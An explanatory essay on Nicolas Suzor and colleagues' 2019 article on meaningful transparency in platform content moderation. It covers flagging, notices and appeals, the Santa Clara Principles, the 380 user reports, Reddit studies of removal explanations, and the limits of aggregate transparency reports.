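# Nicolas Suzor and colleagues on meaningful transparency in content moderation

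## Demands for openness about content moderation before 2019

Platforms moderate content by detecting and restricting posts or accounts that break their rules or the law. Every large social media company does this, but until 2018 most published almost nothing about how they enforced their own rules. Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, tried to specify what these companies should disclose, and to whom. They drew on 380 reports from people whose posts or accounts a platform had restricted, and argued that published totals cannot show whether moderation is fair. By then, campaigners had been pressing internet companies for disclosure for about a decade, and at least three of the article's four authors had taken part.

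### How a post comes to be removed

For years, the rules that platforms published, called community guidelines or community standards, were short and vague, while reviewers worked from longer internal documents full of definitions and examples. As Suzor and colleagues put it, moderators were in effect enforcing different rules from the ones users could read. Instagram's terms, for instance, banned nudity but left unclear what counted as nudity.

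A post can come to a company's attention through a flag, which is a report by a user, a government, a trusted organisation or software that the post may break the rules. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, compared how different sites handled flags from users. On Vine, a short-video service, a flag was a single click with no room for a reason. YouTube led the user through a menu and a sub-menu, and from 2013 it also let them mark the offending moment in the video and add up to 500 characters of explanation. The category they chose affected how soon the report was reviewed. Reports of sexual content involving minors went to the front, and a report of graphic nudity might go ahead of one about drug abuse. In 2014 YouTube also announced a list of "super flaggers", who could report up to 20 videos at a time, and a counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police used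 that status to flag what it saw as extremist material.

When Crawford and Gillespie wrote, YouTube and Twitter still relied entirely on user reports to trigger a review. YouTube introduced machine-learning flagging in June 2017, and by the end of that year software was the first to flag most of the videos the company removed.

Human reviewers decide many flagged cases. According to Crawford and Gillespie, their options are to approve, deny or escalate. Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's global policy management, reported in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) that the company had more than 7,500 reviewers working around the clock in over 40 languages, with weekly audits of their accuracy. Companies often outsource this work, and some moderators have complained that they lack the time, training or support to make considered decisions.

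If the reviewer finds a breach, the platform may delete the post, suspend the account or block the post in one country only. It may also shadowban the user, hiding or demoting their posts without telling them. Otherwise, the platform should send the user a notice saying that it has restricted their post or account, and why. The user may then be able to appeal for a second decision. In the 2010s, platforms provided notices and appeals inconsistently. Crawford and Gillespie found that YouTube gave no specific explanation when it took a video down. Facebook let people appeal the removal of a profile, Page or group, but they could not appeal the removal of a single post until April 2018.

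One of their cases illustrates most of this sequence. A man posted to Facebook a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders* in which two men kiss. Several users flagged it as graphic sexual content, and Facebook removed it. Critics pointed out that pictures of straight couples kissing stayed up, and after a public row the company restored the image and apologised. Press attention served in place of an appeal, which does little to help users whose deleted posts get no coverage.

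### What the first transparency reports counted

Companies' first disclosures were about their dealings with governments. The civil society coalition behind the Santa Clara Principles, a 2018 standard for moderation, later traced the demand for openness to Yahoo, which had given user data to the Chinese government. Two dissidents, Wang Xiaoning and Shi Tao, went to prison as a result. The outcry led to the Global Network Initiative, whose member companies commit to principles on privacy and free expression.

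In April 2010 Google published what became the model for the transparency report, a periodic publication in which a platform gives totals of requests, removals, suspensions or appeals. Google (2010) gave the number of requests it had received from government agencies in each country in the second half of 2009, both for data about users and for the removal of content. It also gave the number of removal requests it had not complied with. According to The Next Web's *Google Launches ‘Government Request Tool’ To Show Censorship Requests* (2010), American agencies made 3,580 requests for data and 123 for removal, and Google complied with about four in five of the removal requests.

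Twitter followed two years later. Kessel (2012), in *Twitter Transparency Report*, credited Google as the inspiration and reported government requests for user information, government requests to withhold content, and copyright holders' takedown notices. Only a few other companies published such reports before the summer of 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency and customers began to ask what American firms were handing over. *Case Study #3*, New America's history of transparency reporting, reports that more than fifty US internet and telecommunications companies took it up.

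Nearly all of this reporting concerned demands from outside the company. The history names two partial exceptions. The marketplace Etsy reported on enforcement of its own policies in July 2015, and Twitter added figures for certain kinds of rule-breaking content in February 2016. In early 2018, Kevin Bankston and Liz Woolery of the think tank New America wrote in Techdirt's *We Need To Shine A Light On Private Online Censorship* that "almost no one" published data on removals under a company's own terms of service. They cited a 2015 index by the research group Ranking Digital Rights, which gave every company it surveyed a failing grade on this point.

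The omission also made the figures on governments less reliable. When a police unit flags a video for breaking YouTube's rules, it makes no legal demand, and any removal is formally YouTube's own decision, so a count of official requests could miss it. Bankston and Woolery wanted companies to report these government flags too, to guard against undue official pressure to censor.

### Onlinecensorship.org and the four authors

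One project collected reports from users, who at least knew what had happened to them. In November 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, launched the website Onlinecensorship.org with the Beirut design firm Visualizing Impact. Anyone who had lost a post or an account on Facebook, Google+, Twitter, Instagram, Flickr or YouTube could file a report there. The site also had a guide to the platforms' appeals procedures. According to the *About Us* page of the project, since renamed Tracking Global Online Censorship, the founders began work in 2012 and won a Knight News Challenge award in 2014.

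The founders were Jillian York of EFF and Ramzi Jaber of Visualizing Impact. A post on the band Coldplay's Facebook page supporting a "Freedom for Palestine" campaign prompted them to act. The post had drawn nearly 7,000 comments, most of them supportive, before it disappeared. It later emerged that Facebook had removed it after several users reported it as abusive.

York, one of the article's four authors, was EFF's director for international freedom of expression. In 2011 she had co-written a set of guiding principles on account deactivation and content removal for companies and users. Sarah Myers West was project strategist for Onlinecensorship.org. She was at the University of Southern California's Annenberg school in 2018 and had moved to the AI Now Institute in New York by the time the article came out. The other two authors, Nicolas Suzor and Andrew Quodling, were at Queensland University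 of Technology in Australia. Suzor is a legal scholar who studies how social networks govern their users. In 2020, after the article was published, he joined the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's parent company.

Two of the four authors had helped to build the project that passed its data to the research team in anonymised form, as they disclose in a footnote. Their involvement gave them unusual access at a time when companies offered researchers little, and it also meant that the reports came in through an advocacy site that already called the practice censorship in its name.

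### April 2018

Within a few days in April 2018, two of the largest platforms disclosed much more than they had before. YouTube went first, reporting on how it enforced its community guidelines between October and December 2017. According to YouTube's *More information, faster removals, more people*, the company removed over 8 million videos in those three months, mostly spam or adult material. Software was the first to flag 6.7 million of them, and YouTube removed 76 percent of those before anyone had watched them. The total excludes videos that disappeared because YouTube closed a whole channel.

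Tarleton Gillespie, a Microsoft researcher and Crawford's co-author on flags, examined the details in Nieman Lab's *Facebook and YouTube just got more transparent. What do we see?* (2018). YouTube had received 9.3 million flags from people in the same period. Ordinary users submitted 94 percent of them, roughly 8.7 million, but their flags led to only 4 percent of the removals, some 330,000 videos. These figures do not give an error rate, since many people can flag the same video. They also cannot be compared with the software's record because, as Gillespie noted, YouTube did not report how many automated flags led to no removal. A news report from May, *New rules challenge Google and Facebook to change the way they moderate* (2018), also found that YouTube sorted human flags by the policy at issue but did not do so for automated flags, which accounted for most removals.

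Facebook released rules instead of figures, publishing what Suzor and colleagues describe as a slightly redacted version of its moderation guidelines. *The Guardian* had published leaked versions the year before, causing a scandal. According to CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018), the leaked rules allowed threats of violence against women and ethnic groups to stay up if they were not too specific. Facebook also introduced appeals for individual posts it had removed as nudity or sexual activity, hate speech or graphic violence, with a person reviewing each appeal, typically within 24 hours.

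Gillespie welcomed all this but doubted that it showed how reviewers really worked. The leaked documents had included test cases and hard examples, which he considered extremely important for getting thousands of reviewers to apply the rules consistently. The news organisation ProPublica had found Facebook's reviewers badly inconsistent even across a handful of posts, a problem that publishing the rules does not reveal.

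### The Santa Clara Principles

On 2 February 2018 a small group of campaigners and academics held a private workshop alongside a conference on content moderation at Santa Clara University in California. They published the resulting *Santa Clara Principles 1.0* (Raicu, Suzor and colleagues, 2018) on 7 May, at a second conference in Washington, and presented it as a minimum and a starting point. Its named authors were four organisations (EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union's Northern California foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and New America's Open Technology Institute) and four individuals (Irina Raicu, Sarah T. Roberts, Suzor and West). York worked on the text for EFF. A revised version followed in 2021.

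The document has three parts, and the first is "numbers". A company should publish how many posts and accounts it received flags about, and how many posts it removed and accounts it suspended. It should then break both counts down in four ways:

- by the category of rule
- by format, such as text, image, video or live stream
- by the source of the flag, keeping governments, trusted flaggers, ordinary users and the different kinds of automated detection apart
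- by the location of the flaggers and of the affected users, where this is apparent

Companies should publish the figures regularly, ideally every quarter, under an open licence and in a machine-readable format. With both counts for each source, an outsider could see, for example, whether posts flagged by governments are removed more often than posts flagged by users. The list does not include appeals or the number of decisions a company reversed, so even with full compliance, outsiders would not have known how often companies admitted mistakes.

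The second part, "notice", applies to every user who loses a post or an account. The message has to contain at least:

- a link, an excerpt or other information that identifies the content
- the specific clause of the guidelines that the company says it broke
- how the company detected and removed it, whether through users, a government, a trusted flagger, software or a legal complaint
- an explanation of how to appeal

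The coalition said that individual flaggers should generally stay anonymous, but that companies should identify government flags unless the law forbids it. Suspended users should be able to read the notice even if they can't get into their accounts. People who flag posts should get a log of their reports and the outcomes. The coalition also wanted companies to give all users detailed guidance in advance, including examples of permitted and forbidden posts and the guidelines that reviewers use.

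The coalition considered an appeal meaningful only if the case was reviewed by a person or panel not involved in the first decision. The user also had to be able to submit further information and receive the result with enough reasoning to understand it. The coalition added that independent external review might become important in the long term.

The April disclosures met these standards only in part. YouTube had not yet published its reasons for removal but promised to do so by the end of the year. Facebook's new appeals covered three kinds of violation, and Bickert said the chance to supply more context was still to come. New America's *OTI and Coalition Press Tech Platforms for More Transparency and Accountability* (2018) called the disclosures a good start. The principles did not address which posts a platform should remove, which probably made it easier for groups with different views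 on speech to agree on them.

Suzor and colleagues, who submitted their article on 24 May, write that the principles rested partly on their own preliminary findings. For example, the principles demand a link to the removed post, and many users in the article's data could not tell which post had got them into trouble. The Internet Policy Observatory at the University of Pennsylvania helped to fund both the workshop and the research. The article is better read as the research behind the principles and an argument that they did not go far enough. The people and evidence overlap too much for it to confirm independently that the principles asked for the right things.

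By then nearly everyone in the debate favoured transparency, but they meant different things by it. Bankston and Woolery wanted counts that policymakers could use, and admitted that earlier calls had lacked specifics. Facebook meant disclosing its rulebook. York wanted users to learn whether a government had flagged them. Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, complained that calls for greater transparency had become "so common as to be nearly vacant", though he also demanded much more of it, including on-screen signals showing users when a swarm of troll accounts was replying to a post. Suzor and colleagues quote his complaint in their opening paragraphs and try to address the vagueness by establishing which information people need and which people need it, starting with users whose posts had disappeared.

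## What 380 users reported and what the authors said users should be told

Users sent the 380 reports to Onlinecensorship.org between November 2015 and August 2017, and most concerned Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. Many included a detailed account in the user's own words. Suzor and colleagues read every report and grouped the complaints by theme, looking for problems caused by the user's lack of information about the decision or about moderation in general. They also counted how many users made certain kinds of statement. One report could fall under several headings.

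| What the user reported | Reports | Share of 380 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure what content had triggered the action | 108 | 28% |
| Confident that they understood the action | 190 | 50% |
| Offered their own theory of the platform's motives | 214 | 56% |
| Suspected political motives | 96 | 25% |
| Believed that software was involved | 50 | 13% |
| Suspected a shadowban or other undisclosed measures | 17 | 4% |

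A user could feel confident without having heard the reason from the platform. The 190 confident users and the 214 with theories of their own add up to 404, which is more than the 380 users in total, so at least 24 people belonged to both groups.

The authors found four gaps in what users knew: which content had prompted the moderation, what was wrong with it, who had made the decision, and how the platform had come to look at it.

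### Which post, and which rule

An Australian ran a Facebook page that many people contributed to. Facebook suspended the page, saying only that one of the posts contained "malicious or misleading content". The owner guessed that it was either a post about authoritarianism in American politics or one about a Chinese plan for a global power grid, and concluded that this was political censorship. When the owner reached Facebook's support staff and offered to delete the post, the staff cited a no-tolerance policy and still did not identify it.

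Suzor and colleagues recommended that every notice include the post's web address or a sufficiently detailed extract. They saw no major technical obstacle, because a reviewer is presumably looking at a particular post when making a decision, but some platforms might have to change their workflows to include this information in the notice. They also wanted users to be able to find the notice later, since a message inside an app can disappear.

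Some users get no notice. One Twitter user, who advertised an organic farm shop, viewed their own account through Tor, a browser that hides its user's location, and saw tweets that were missing in an ordinary browser. The user suspected a shadowban over posts about genetically modified ingredients and Hillary Clinton. The authors could not verify this, but thought that if it was true, Twitter had most likely blocked the tweets in certain countries. Without a notice, the user had no way to tell.

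Suzor and colleagues did not ask platforms to give up shadowbans. Platforms use them against spammers, who open new accounts as soon as they know they've been caught. A court order may also forbid a company to notify the user. The authors therefore asked for "great care", warning that users who know that shadowbans exist may also blame them for technical faults. But they also recommended that platforms tell users whenever they remove a post or hide it from particular audiences. The two recommendations are not quite consistent, because a platform that always gives notice can't shadowban anyone.

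Even users who knew which post was at issue often did not know what was wrong with it. Facebook twice suspended one woman for 30 days. Her latest post complained about a car salesman who had refused to talk to her and spoke only to her sons. She wrote that it contained "no threats, no harassment, and no vulgarity". Facebook told her to read the community standards, but she read them and could not find a rule she had broken.

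The authors thought naming the rule would be enough in some cases, but other users needed the rule itself explained. One user, whom Facebook had banned for a homophobic slur and earlier for calling rape "a natural instinct", saw both remarks as mere opinions and pointed out that pages mocking autism stayed up. The authors suggested that platforms use moderation more to educate users than to punish them.

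That will not work for everyone. Twitter suspended another user after a discussion of "Pizzagate", a hoax about a child-trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant, and the user took the suspension as proof that the story was true. Probably no notice would have changed this user's mind.

### Who decided, and who complained

Users on opposite political sides believed Facebook's moderators were against them. A conservative thought the company had hired millennials who could not tell personal offence from actual offence. Another user suspected male moderators of hostility to feminists. This user reported being suspended five times for fairly innocuous posts, such as one on how much more often women attempt suicide than men, while violently misogynistic posts they had flagged stayed up. Reviewers may have treated both users badly, but their theories about Facebook's political bias can't both be right.

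To address such suspicions, Suzor and colleagues wanted platforms to publish the age, nationality, race and gender make-up of their moderation teams, without identifying who had decided a given case. They also asked for the training materials and guidelines, and for an explanation of how each company keeps its decisions consistent and how consistent they are in practice. The demographic figures look like the weakest part of the proposal, because a conservative who learned that most reviewers were in their twenties would probably feel vindicated. The case for publishing nationality is stronger, since reviewers can misjudge a post when they don't know the country. Facebook representatives blamed a lack of local knowledge for the decision to ban the accounts of an insurgent group in Myanmar that was resisting the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya.

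The remaining gap concerned user reports, or flags. A Syrian activist believed that supporters of Assad and Putin were reporting the activist's Facebook posts en masse, and that the volume of reports triggered automatic deletions and suspensions. Many of the 50 users who suspected that software was involved also feared that organised groups were exploiting it. A Turkish user blamed government-paid "cyber agents" for three successive 30-day bans.

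The authors recommended that platforms tell users more about how a post came up for review. They thought the notice should presumably say if a government had complained or the platform had detected the post itself. They could not settle whether it should identify private individuals who flagged a post. By analogy with due process in law, people facing a sanction are entitled to know their accuser, but naming the accuser may put that person in danger. Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites, had passed on the identities of people who complained about the neo-Nazi site *The Daily Stormer*, and those people were then harassed and abused. The authors concluded that some further disclosure was probably necessary but that nobody yet knew what good practice looked like.

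Under the compromise in the Santa Clara Principles, platforms would identify governments that flag posts but keep ordinary flaggers anonymous. This would not have helped the Syrian or the Turkish user much, because both feared people who flagged posts for a government while looking like ordinary users. A platform could disclose that many accounts had flagged a post at once without naming them, but this would not show whether they had coordinated.

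Making moderation more visible can also affect people who only witness it. Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues (2021), in *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?*, tested whether bystanders care who moderated a post. They concluded that showing the moderator may discourage bystanders from intervening, because their own efforts then seem unnecessary.

### What the reports can support

The counts describe only these 380 people, who had found an advocacy site and cared enough to fill in its form. Suzor and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were a tiny proportion of those affected and perhaps more aggrieved than average. The 28 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many moderated users can't identify the offending post. The counts could understate shadowbans, however, because users who never suspected one had nothing to report.

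The reports also give only the users' side, so the authors could not establish whether the post about the car salesman broke a rule, or whether software had deleted the Syrian activist's posts. They report no measure of how often two readers classified a report the same way. This matters most for the count of 214, where a reader had to judge whether a statement was the user's own theory. A reading by an outside team would have been especially useful because two of the authors had helped build the project that collected the reports.

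None of this seriously weakens the simplest recommendations. A few notices that fail to identify the post are enough to show that the problem exists, and adding a link takes little effort. The causal claim has weaker support. The authors suspect that users invent theories because platforms explain so little, but they had no comparison group of users who had received good explanations. Someone who already thought Facebook was hostile to conservatives might well have still thought so after reading a careful notice.

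For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had lost a post, rather than relying on people to seek out a site about censorship. Of these users, 37 percent did not understand why their post was removed, 29 percent expressed some frustration, and only 18 percent accepted that the removal was appropriate. Reddit did not automatically tell users about removals, and those who got no notification made up theories about how moderation worked, much as the 380 users had. The questions differed too much to compare percentages directly, but the confusion is clearly not limited to people who complain to campaigners.

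As the authors point out, the 380 reports do not include people who flag posts. These people also have grievances about secrecy. A German study by Das NETTZ (2025), an organisation that works against online hate, found that about half of the people surveyed had reported problematic content. Those who had not done so said they did not trust the platforms and felt that reporting was futile. Many suspected that platforms made the process complicated on purpose.

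### Whether explanations teach users the rules

Suzor and colleagues expected better explanations to help users learn the rules and trust the process. Virkkunen (2026), an executive vice-president of the European Commission, noted that EU law now requires clear explanations for removals. Most of the evidence on the effects of explanations comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators run each community, or subreddit, and decide whether to explain a removal.

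The best-known study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), appeared in the same year as the article. It analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining removals was associated with lower odds of later removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. This helps large platforms, which could not have people write millions of individual messages. But the study was observational, and moderators who explain removals may run communities where users learn the rules more easily anyway.

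Removal explanations on Reddit are often public, so they can also reach users whose own posts weren't removed. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, collected 85.5 million posts from two large subreddits and matched users who had seen someone else's removal explanation with similar users who had not. Those who had seen one went on to post and interact more, which is evidence about participation but little evidence about whether they had learned the rules.

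In a more recent study, *Balancing Acts*, Shan and Qiu compared how users' behaviour changed from before to after a post was removed with how it changed over the same period in users who had not lost a post. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts received more upvotes. According to Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, the data covered about 10,000 users, 40 subreddits and more than 99,000 posts, and the improvement was larger when users received explanations or guidelines. Comparing changes in behaviour deals with fixed differences between users better than a simple comparison would, but the moderators still chose which users received explanations.

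If explanations help, it does not follow that longer ones help more. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They scored each user on three outcomes:

- self-censorship, an unusually steep drop in posting
- resistance, an unusually high rate of further moderation
- compliance, the absence of both

Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, and the association was several times stronger for harmful or illegal content than for account problems, such as an account being too new. Messages that gave causal reasons were associated with less resistance. These findings favour platforms giving a short, specific reason rather than a long explanation.

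Zhou and colleagues also found that compliance was highest after messages from bots, by about 8 points out of 100 compared with shared moderator-team accounts and about 5 compared with moderators' personal accounts. They suggest that users take automated messages less personally. Different kinds of cases may explain part of the gap, since over half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, compared with about 15 percent of messages from personal accounts. But bots still had an advantage within each type of violation. The researchers found these events through moderators' explanations, so their data can't show what happens when users get no explanation, and they make no causal claim.

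Studies with stronger designs exist, but most test something other than an explanation. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. Facebook's software scored comments for likely rule-breaking and acted on those above certain thresholds, so the researchers could compare comments just above and just below a threshold. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, but hiding one had no significant effect.

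Facebook told users when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, consider this the most straightforward explanation of the difference. It can't be the whole explanation, because rule-breaking also fell among other people in the thread, who had received no notice. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues thought deletion had kept conversations from deteriorating.

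Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after someone reported them, which cut views of such comments by 12 percent. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as users wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent. Users in neither trial changed how often they visited, how much they read or wrote, or how much offensive material they posted.

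The two researchers infer that silently hiding content teaches no one anything, and that platforms should combine it with feedback to authors. Their results support this less than they seem to, because the trials randomly assigned readers to a filtered or unfiltered view of the site, but did not randomly assign authors to have their posts hidden or to receive a reason. The researchers acknowledge that versions with notice remain untested.

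One researcher reported hateful posts on Twitter at random, which made the site more likely to remove them. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), the people who wrote those posts were no less likely to post hate again, although the people they had attacked became more active. Here too, the researcher randomized which posts to report, not what Twitter told the people who wrote them. The result counts against the idea that removal alone teaches people not to reoffend, at least for people who post hate.

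The clearest randomised evidence that specific guidance works comes from guidance given before the user posts. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a Reddit feature that checks a draft against the community's rules while the user is writing. It can show a message, block the post or send it to a moderator. In an experiment with 97,616 posters in 33 subreddits over 63 days, the feature increased the number of posts that were still up after 72 hours. It was about as effective for veterans as for newcomers. Some of the increase may have come from blocking bad drafts rather than from users learning the rules.

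### Boilerplate and trust

Trust is harder to measure from posting records. In their survey of 907 Reddit users, Jhaver and colleagues found that those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again, as were those who had read the community's rules. People who read the rules may already be better disposed towards moderators. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which referring users to generic guidelines made a removal seem less fair. Facebook had referred the woman with the complaint about the car salesman to such guidelines.

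Interviews with people who earn money on YouTube show that a notice can be formally adequate and still tell the user little. For *Defaulting to boilerplate answers, they didn’t engage in a genuine conversation* (2023), Ma and Kou interviewed 28 YouTubers for about an hour each between January and October 2021. They recruited people who had experienced moderation, partly by searching for complaints on social media, so this too is a sample of dissatisfied users. Many of the cases concerned lost advertising income, a penalty that rarely comes up in the 2019 article.

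One of the YouTubers, who made history videos, asked for a human review after YouTube restricted advertising on his video about the American debate over slavery in the 1850s. The reviewer upheld the decision under the heading "harmful or dangerous acts", for which YouTube's examples were dramatic stunts and eating things that people shouldn't eat. "There's no food in it", the YouTuber told the researchers. He knew which video was at issue and which rule YouTube had applied, two of the main things that platforms should tell users under the Santa Clara Principles, but he still had no idea what he had done wrong. Suzor and colleagues had asked that platforms also explain why they concluded that a post broke a rule.

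Another participant, who compiled clips from films, re-edited a video 17 times to find the offending passage. Each version took an hour or more to export and upload. A third got a decision reversed but never learned what the reviewer had found, so the success didn't help with the next video. Ma and Kou concluded that creators wanted noticeable notification of every penalty, reasons detailed enough to act on, access to a person who would answer, and help learning the rules.

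Platforms have a reason to withhold some detail, since people who want to evade the rules can use it too. But in copyright cases, YouTube's notices already gave the times in the video at which the disputed material appeared. These lists could be incomplete. One YouTuber described blurring a segment, rendering the video again and uploading it, then being notified about a different segment. The YouTuber said this happened more than 20 times with a single video.

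## Why totals are not enough and what researchers need

A user can learn from a good notice why a platform removed one post. But the Turkish user who blamed "cyber agents" was worried about whether Facebook let a government's supporters silence its critics. No notice could have settled that, because the answer depends on how Facebook handled thousands of other people's posts. Suzor and colleagues considered such worries about bias and undue influence much harder to address than the gaps in notices. Outsiders would have to investigate them, and the published totals were of little use for that.

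### Disclosure and accountability

Suzor and colleagues doubted the assumption, common among people who call for transparency, that a company becomes more accountable and more trusted when it discloses more. They treated transparency as one part of rendering account, in which a company explains its decisions to independent people who can judge the explanation and press for change. A company can publish a great deal without rendering account if nobody can use what it publishes.

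Suzor and colleagues took this idea of an audience from *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen policies that require organisations to publish specific facts. The policies worked only when people received facts they wanted at a time and in a form that let them act. In 2002, for example, the Bush administration introduced colour-coded terrorism alerts, but millions of Americans did not know what to do when the level rose, and many eventually ignored the alerts.

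In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) describe how disclosure can lead a company to improve. Consumers have to see the information, understand it and choose differently, and then the company has to notice and improve. The process can fail at any step. It can also backfire. Hospitals that must report only some aspects of patient safety may let the others get worse, or discourage high-risk patients.

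Many of these policies rely on customers to act on the information. A diner can avoid a restaurant with a poor hygiene grade, but a Facebook user can do very little with the number of posts the company removed last quarter. Suzor and colleagues therefore looked to academics, journalists and civil society groups, who could interpret complicated data for everyone else. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, likewise argued that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience.

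### An invented example

In an invented example, a platform removes 10,000 posts in three months, half by speakers of one language and half by speakers of another. Of these removals, 500 are wrongful, meaning the posts broke no rule.

| | Errors split evenly | Errors split unevenly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Wrongful removals in the first group | 250 of 5,000 (5%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) |
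| Wrongful removals in the second group | 250 of 5,000 (5%) | 450 of 5,000 (9%) |

With the uneven split, the second group's error rate is nine times the first group's, but the published total does not change. Breaking the total down by language would not reveal the difference, since each group has 5,000 removals either way.

Most reports would leave out the 500, because a company can't count its mistakes until someone rechecks the decisions. Facebook did publish the number of posts it had restored, as EFF noted in a critique during the COVID-19 pandemic. But restorations depend partly on who appeals. Suppose 40 of the 50 wronged users in the first group appeal and win, but only 45 of the 450 in the second group do, perhaps because the appeal form is not in their language. The platform would report 85 restorations, split almost equally between the groups.

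Researchers with records of the individual decisions (disaggregated data) could find the difference without rechecking all 10,000. They could draw 400 removals at random from each group and ask fluent speakers to judge the posts. They would expect about 20 wrongful removals in each sample if the errors were evenly split, and about 4 in one and 36 in the other if they were not. That gap is far too large to be due to chance.

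Researchers would need the text and language of each post. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) point out in *Trading nuance for scale?* that the EU's later database of moderation decisions does not require platforms to report the language. Fluent speakers judging the posts would also disagree about some of them, so the error rates would depend partly on who judged. A sample of removals also leaves out posts that a platform wrongly left up, which can matter more than wrongful removals. EFF writes that Facebook's failure to detect hate speech against the Rohingya contributed to widespread violence in Myanmar.

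### Finding the cause

Even if researchers found the 9 percent, they would not yet know why it occurred. The detection software might handle the second language badly, the company might have too few reviewers who speak it, or an organised group might be flagging its speakers. Suzor and colleagues therefore asked for large-scale data on individual decisions and for access to do in-depth qualitative research on how software and people make those decisions inside the company. EFF later asked for some of the basic facts such research would need, including the number of moderators for each language and whether any language had no native speaker to judge context.

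Suzor and colleagues also wanted to compare platforms with one another and over time, as rules and software changed. They did not want to fix the list of questions in advance, because new problems would come up. They thought the work might require new institutions to support researchers in many countries who know the local context. It might also need money from funders and help from journalists and campaigners. The proposal for new institutions is the least developed part of the article, which does not say who would run them or choose the researchers.

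Researchers' access to platform data was getting worse when Suzor and colleagues wrote. Researchers had relied on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software retrieve a platform's data, although companies had designed them mainly for commercial use. Facebook restricted its APIs further after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Suzor and colleagues speculated that platforms resist detailed disclosure because it might eventually lead to restrictions on what they do. That is plausible, but Facebook also had an obvious privacy reason to limit access after Cambridge Analytica.

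### Reports as theatre

Suzor and colleagues warn that a company can use transparency as "theater to ward off claims for greater accountability". It publishes a report, appears open, and avoids regulation that could impose penalties.

This warning draws partly on Parsons's *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* (2017), which applied the test from *Full Disclosure* to telecommunications companies' reports on government demands for customer data. Parsons found that the reports had changed some corporate behaviour and interested stakeholders, but had largely failed to make governments more accountable. Canadian companies routinely left out how they helped with surveillance when the law did not require them to. Parsons concluded that such reports may conceal as much as they reveal. This is good evidence of selective disclosure, but it comes from a different industry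 and does not establish that companies published the reports to prevent regulation.

Later work on technology companies gives the warning some support. Reid, Ringel and Pendleton, in *Transparency reports as CSR reports*, classify transparency reports as corporate social responsibility reporting, which generally gives companies legitimacy. Gorwa and Garton Ash, in *Democratic Transparency in the Platform Society*, argue that corporate transparency has a mixed record and often needs regulatory oversight. Legal duties are not enough either. Gorwa and Garton Ash cite a survey of mandatory reporting on chemical spills in the United States, which suggested that the disclosed figures may have been as little as a quarter of what they should have been.

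Disclosure can also fail when a company is honest. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) list ten limitations of transparency, including that people can see inside a system without understanding how it behaves. They suggest asking what people are looking at, what good comes from seeing it, and what they can't see. YouTube's April 2018 report does reasonably well on the first two questions, but it doesn't show how many removals were mistakes.

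Suzor and West had just helped to write the Santa Clara Principles, a standard that calls for companies to publish totals, so the warning about theatre was awkward for them. In the article, they and their co-authors call such figures "a useful starting point" for analysing moderation as a system. This is a reasonable but partial answer. Researchers who saw a sudden rise in removals after government flags would know where to look, but the platform in the invented example could publish every number in the principles without revealing that one group's error rate was 9 percent. A company that met the standard could also present itself as open, and the campaigners who wrote the standard would find that claim harder to dispute.

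### The cost of detailed records

Daphne Keller, who directs Stanford's Program on Platform Regulation, had campaigned for transparency for years. In *Some Humility About Transparency*, she admitted that she did not know exactly what she was asking for, and doubted that many others did. Lawmakers were about to make some disclosure compulsory, and she thought every requirement would have drawbacks. A platform might adopt cruder rules because they make decisions easier to classify. A shop or news site might close its comments section. A small platform might accept a takeover by a giant that already had the reporting tools. If the law prescribed very detailed categories, platforms might also adopt much the same rules and features.

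Keller therefore wanted lawmakers to take their time, allow for different kinds of platforms, and avoid changing the requirements once companies had rebuilt their systems. She would insist on exact counts of government orders but tolerate modest errors in counts of removals under a platform's own rules.

Keller agrees with the article about the limits of totals. She writes that aggregate data reveal only what the platforms think is going on, and that independent researchers need to see the removed content to find mistakes and bias. She disagrees with Suzor and colleagues about how much else to collect. They wanted data for questions nobody had yet thought to ask, whereas Keller thinks researchers have a limited "budget" and should request what they can best use.

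Suzor and colleagues could reply that only the largest platforms need to keep such extensive records, and Keller accepts that this might be justified. They could also point to sampling, since 800 posts were enough in the invented example. Sampling reduces the work of checking decisions, but the platform still has to store the removed posts so that they can be sampled.

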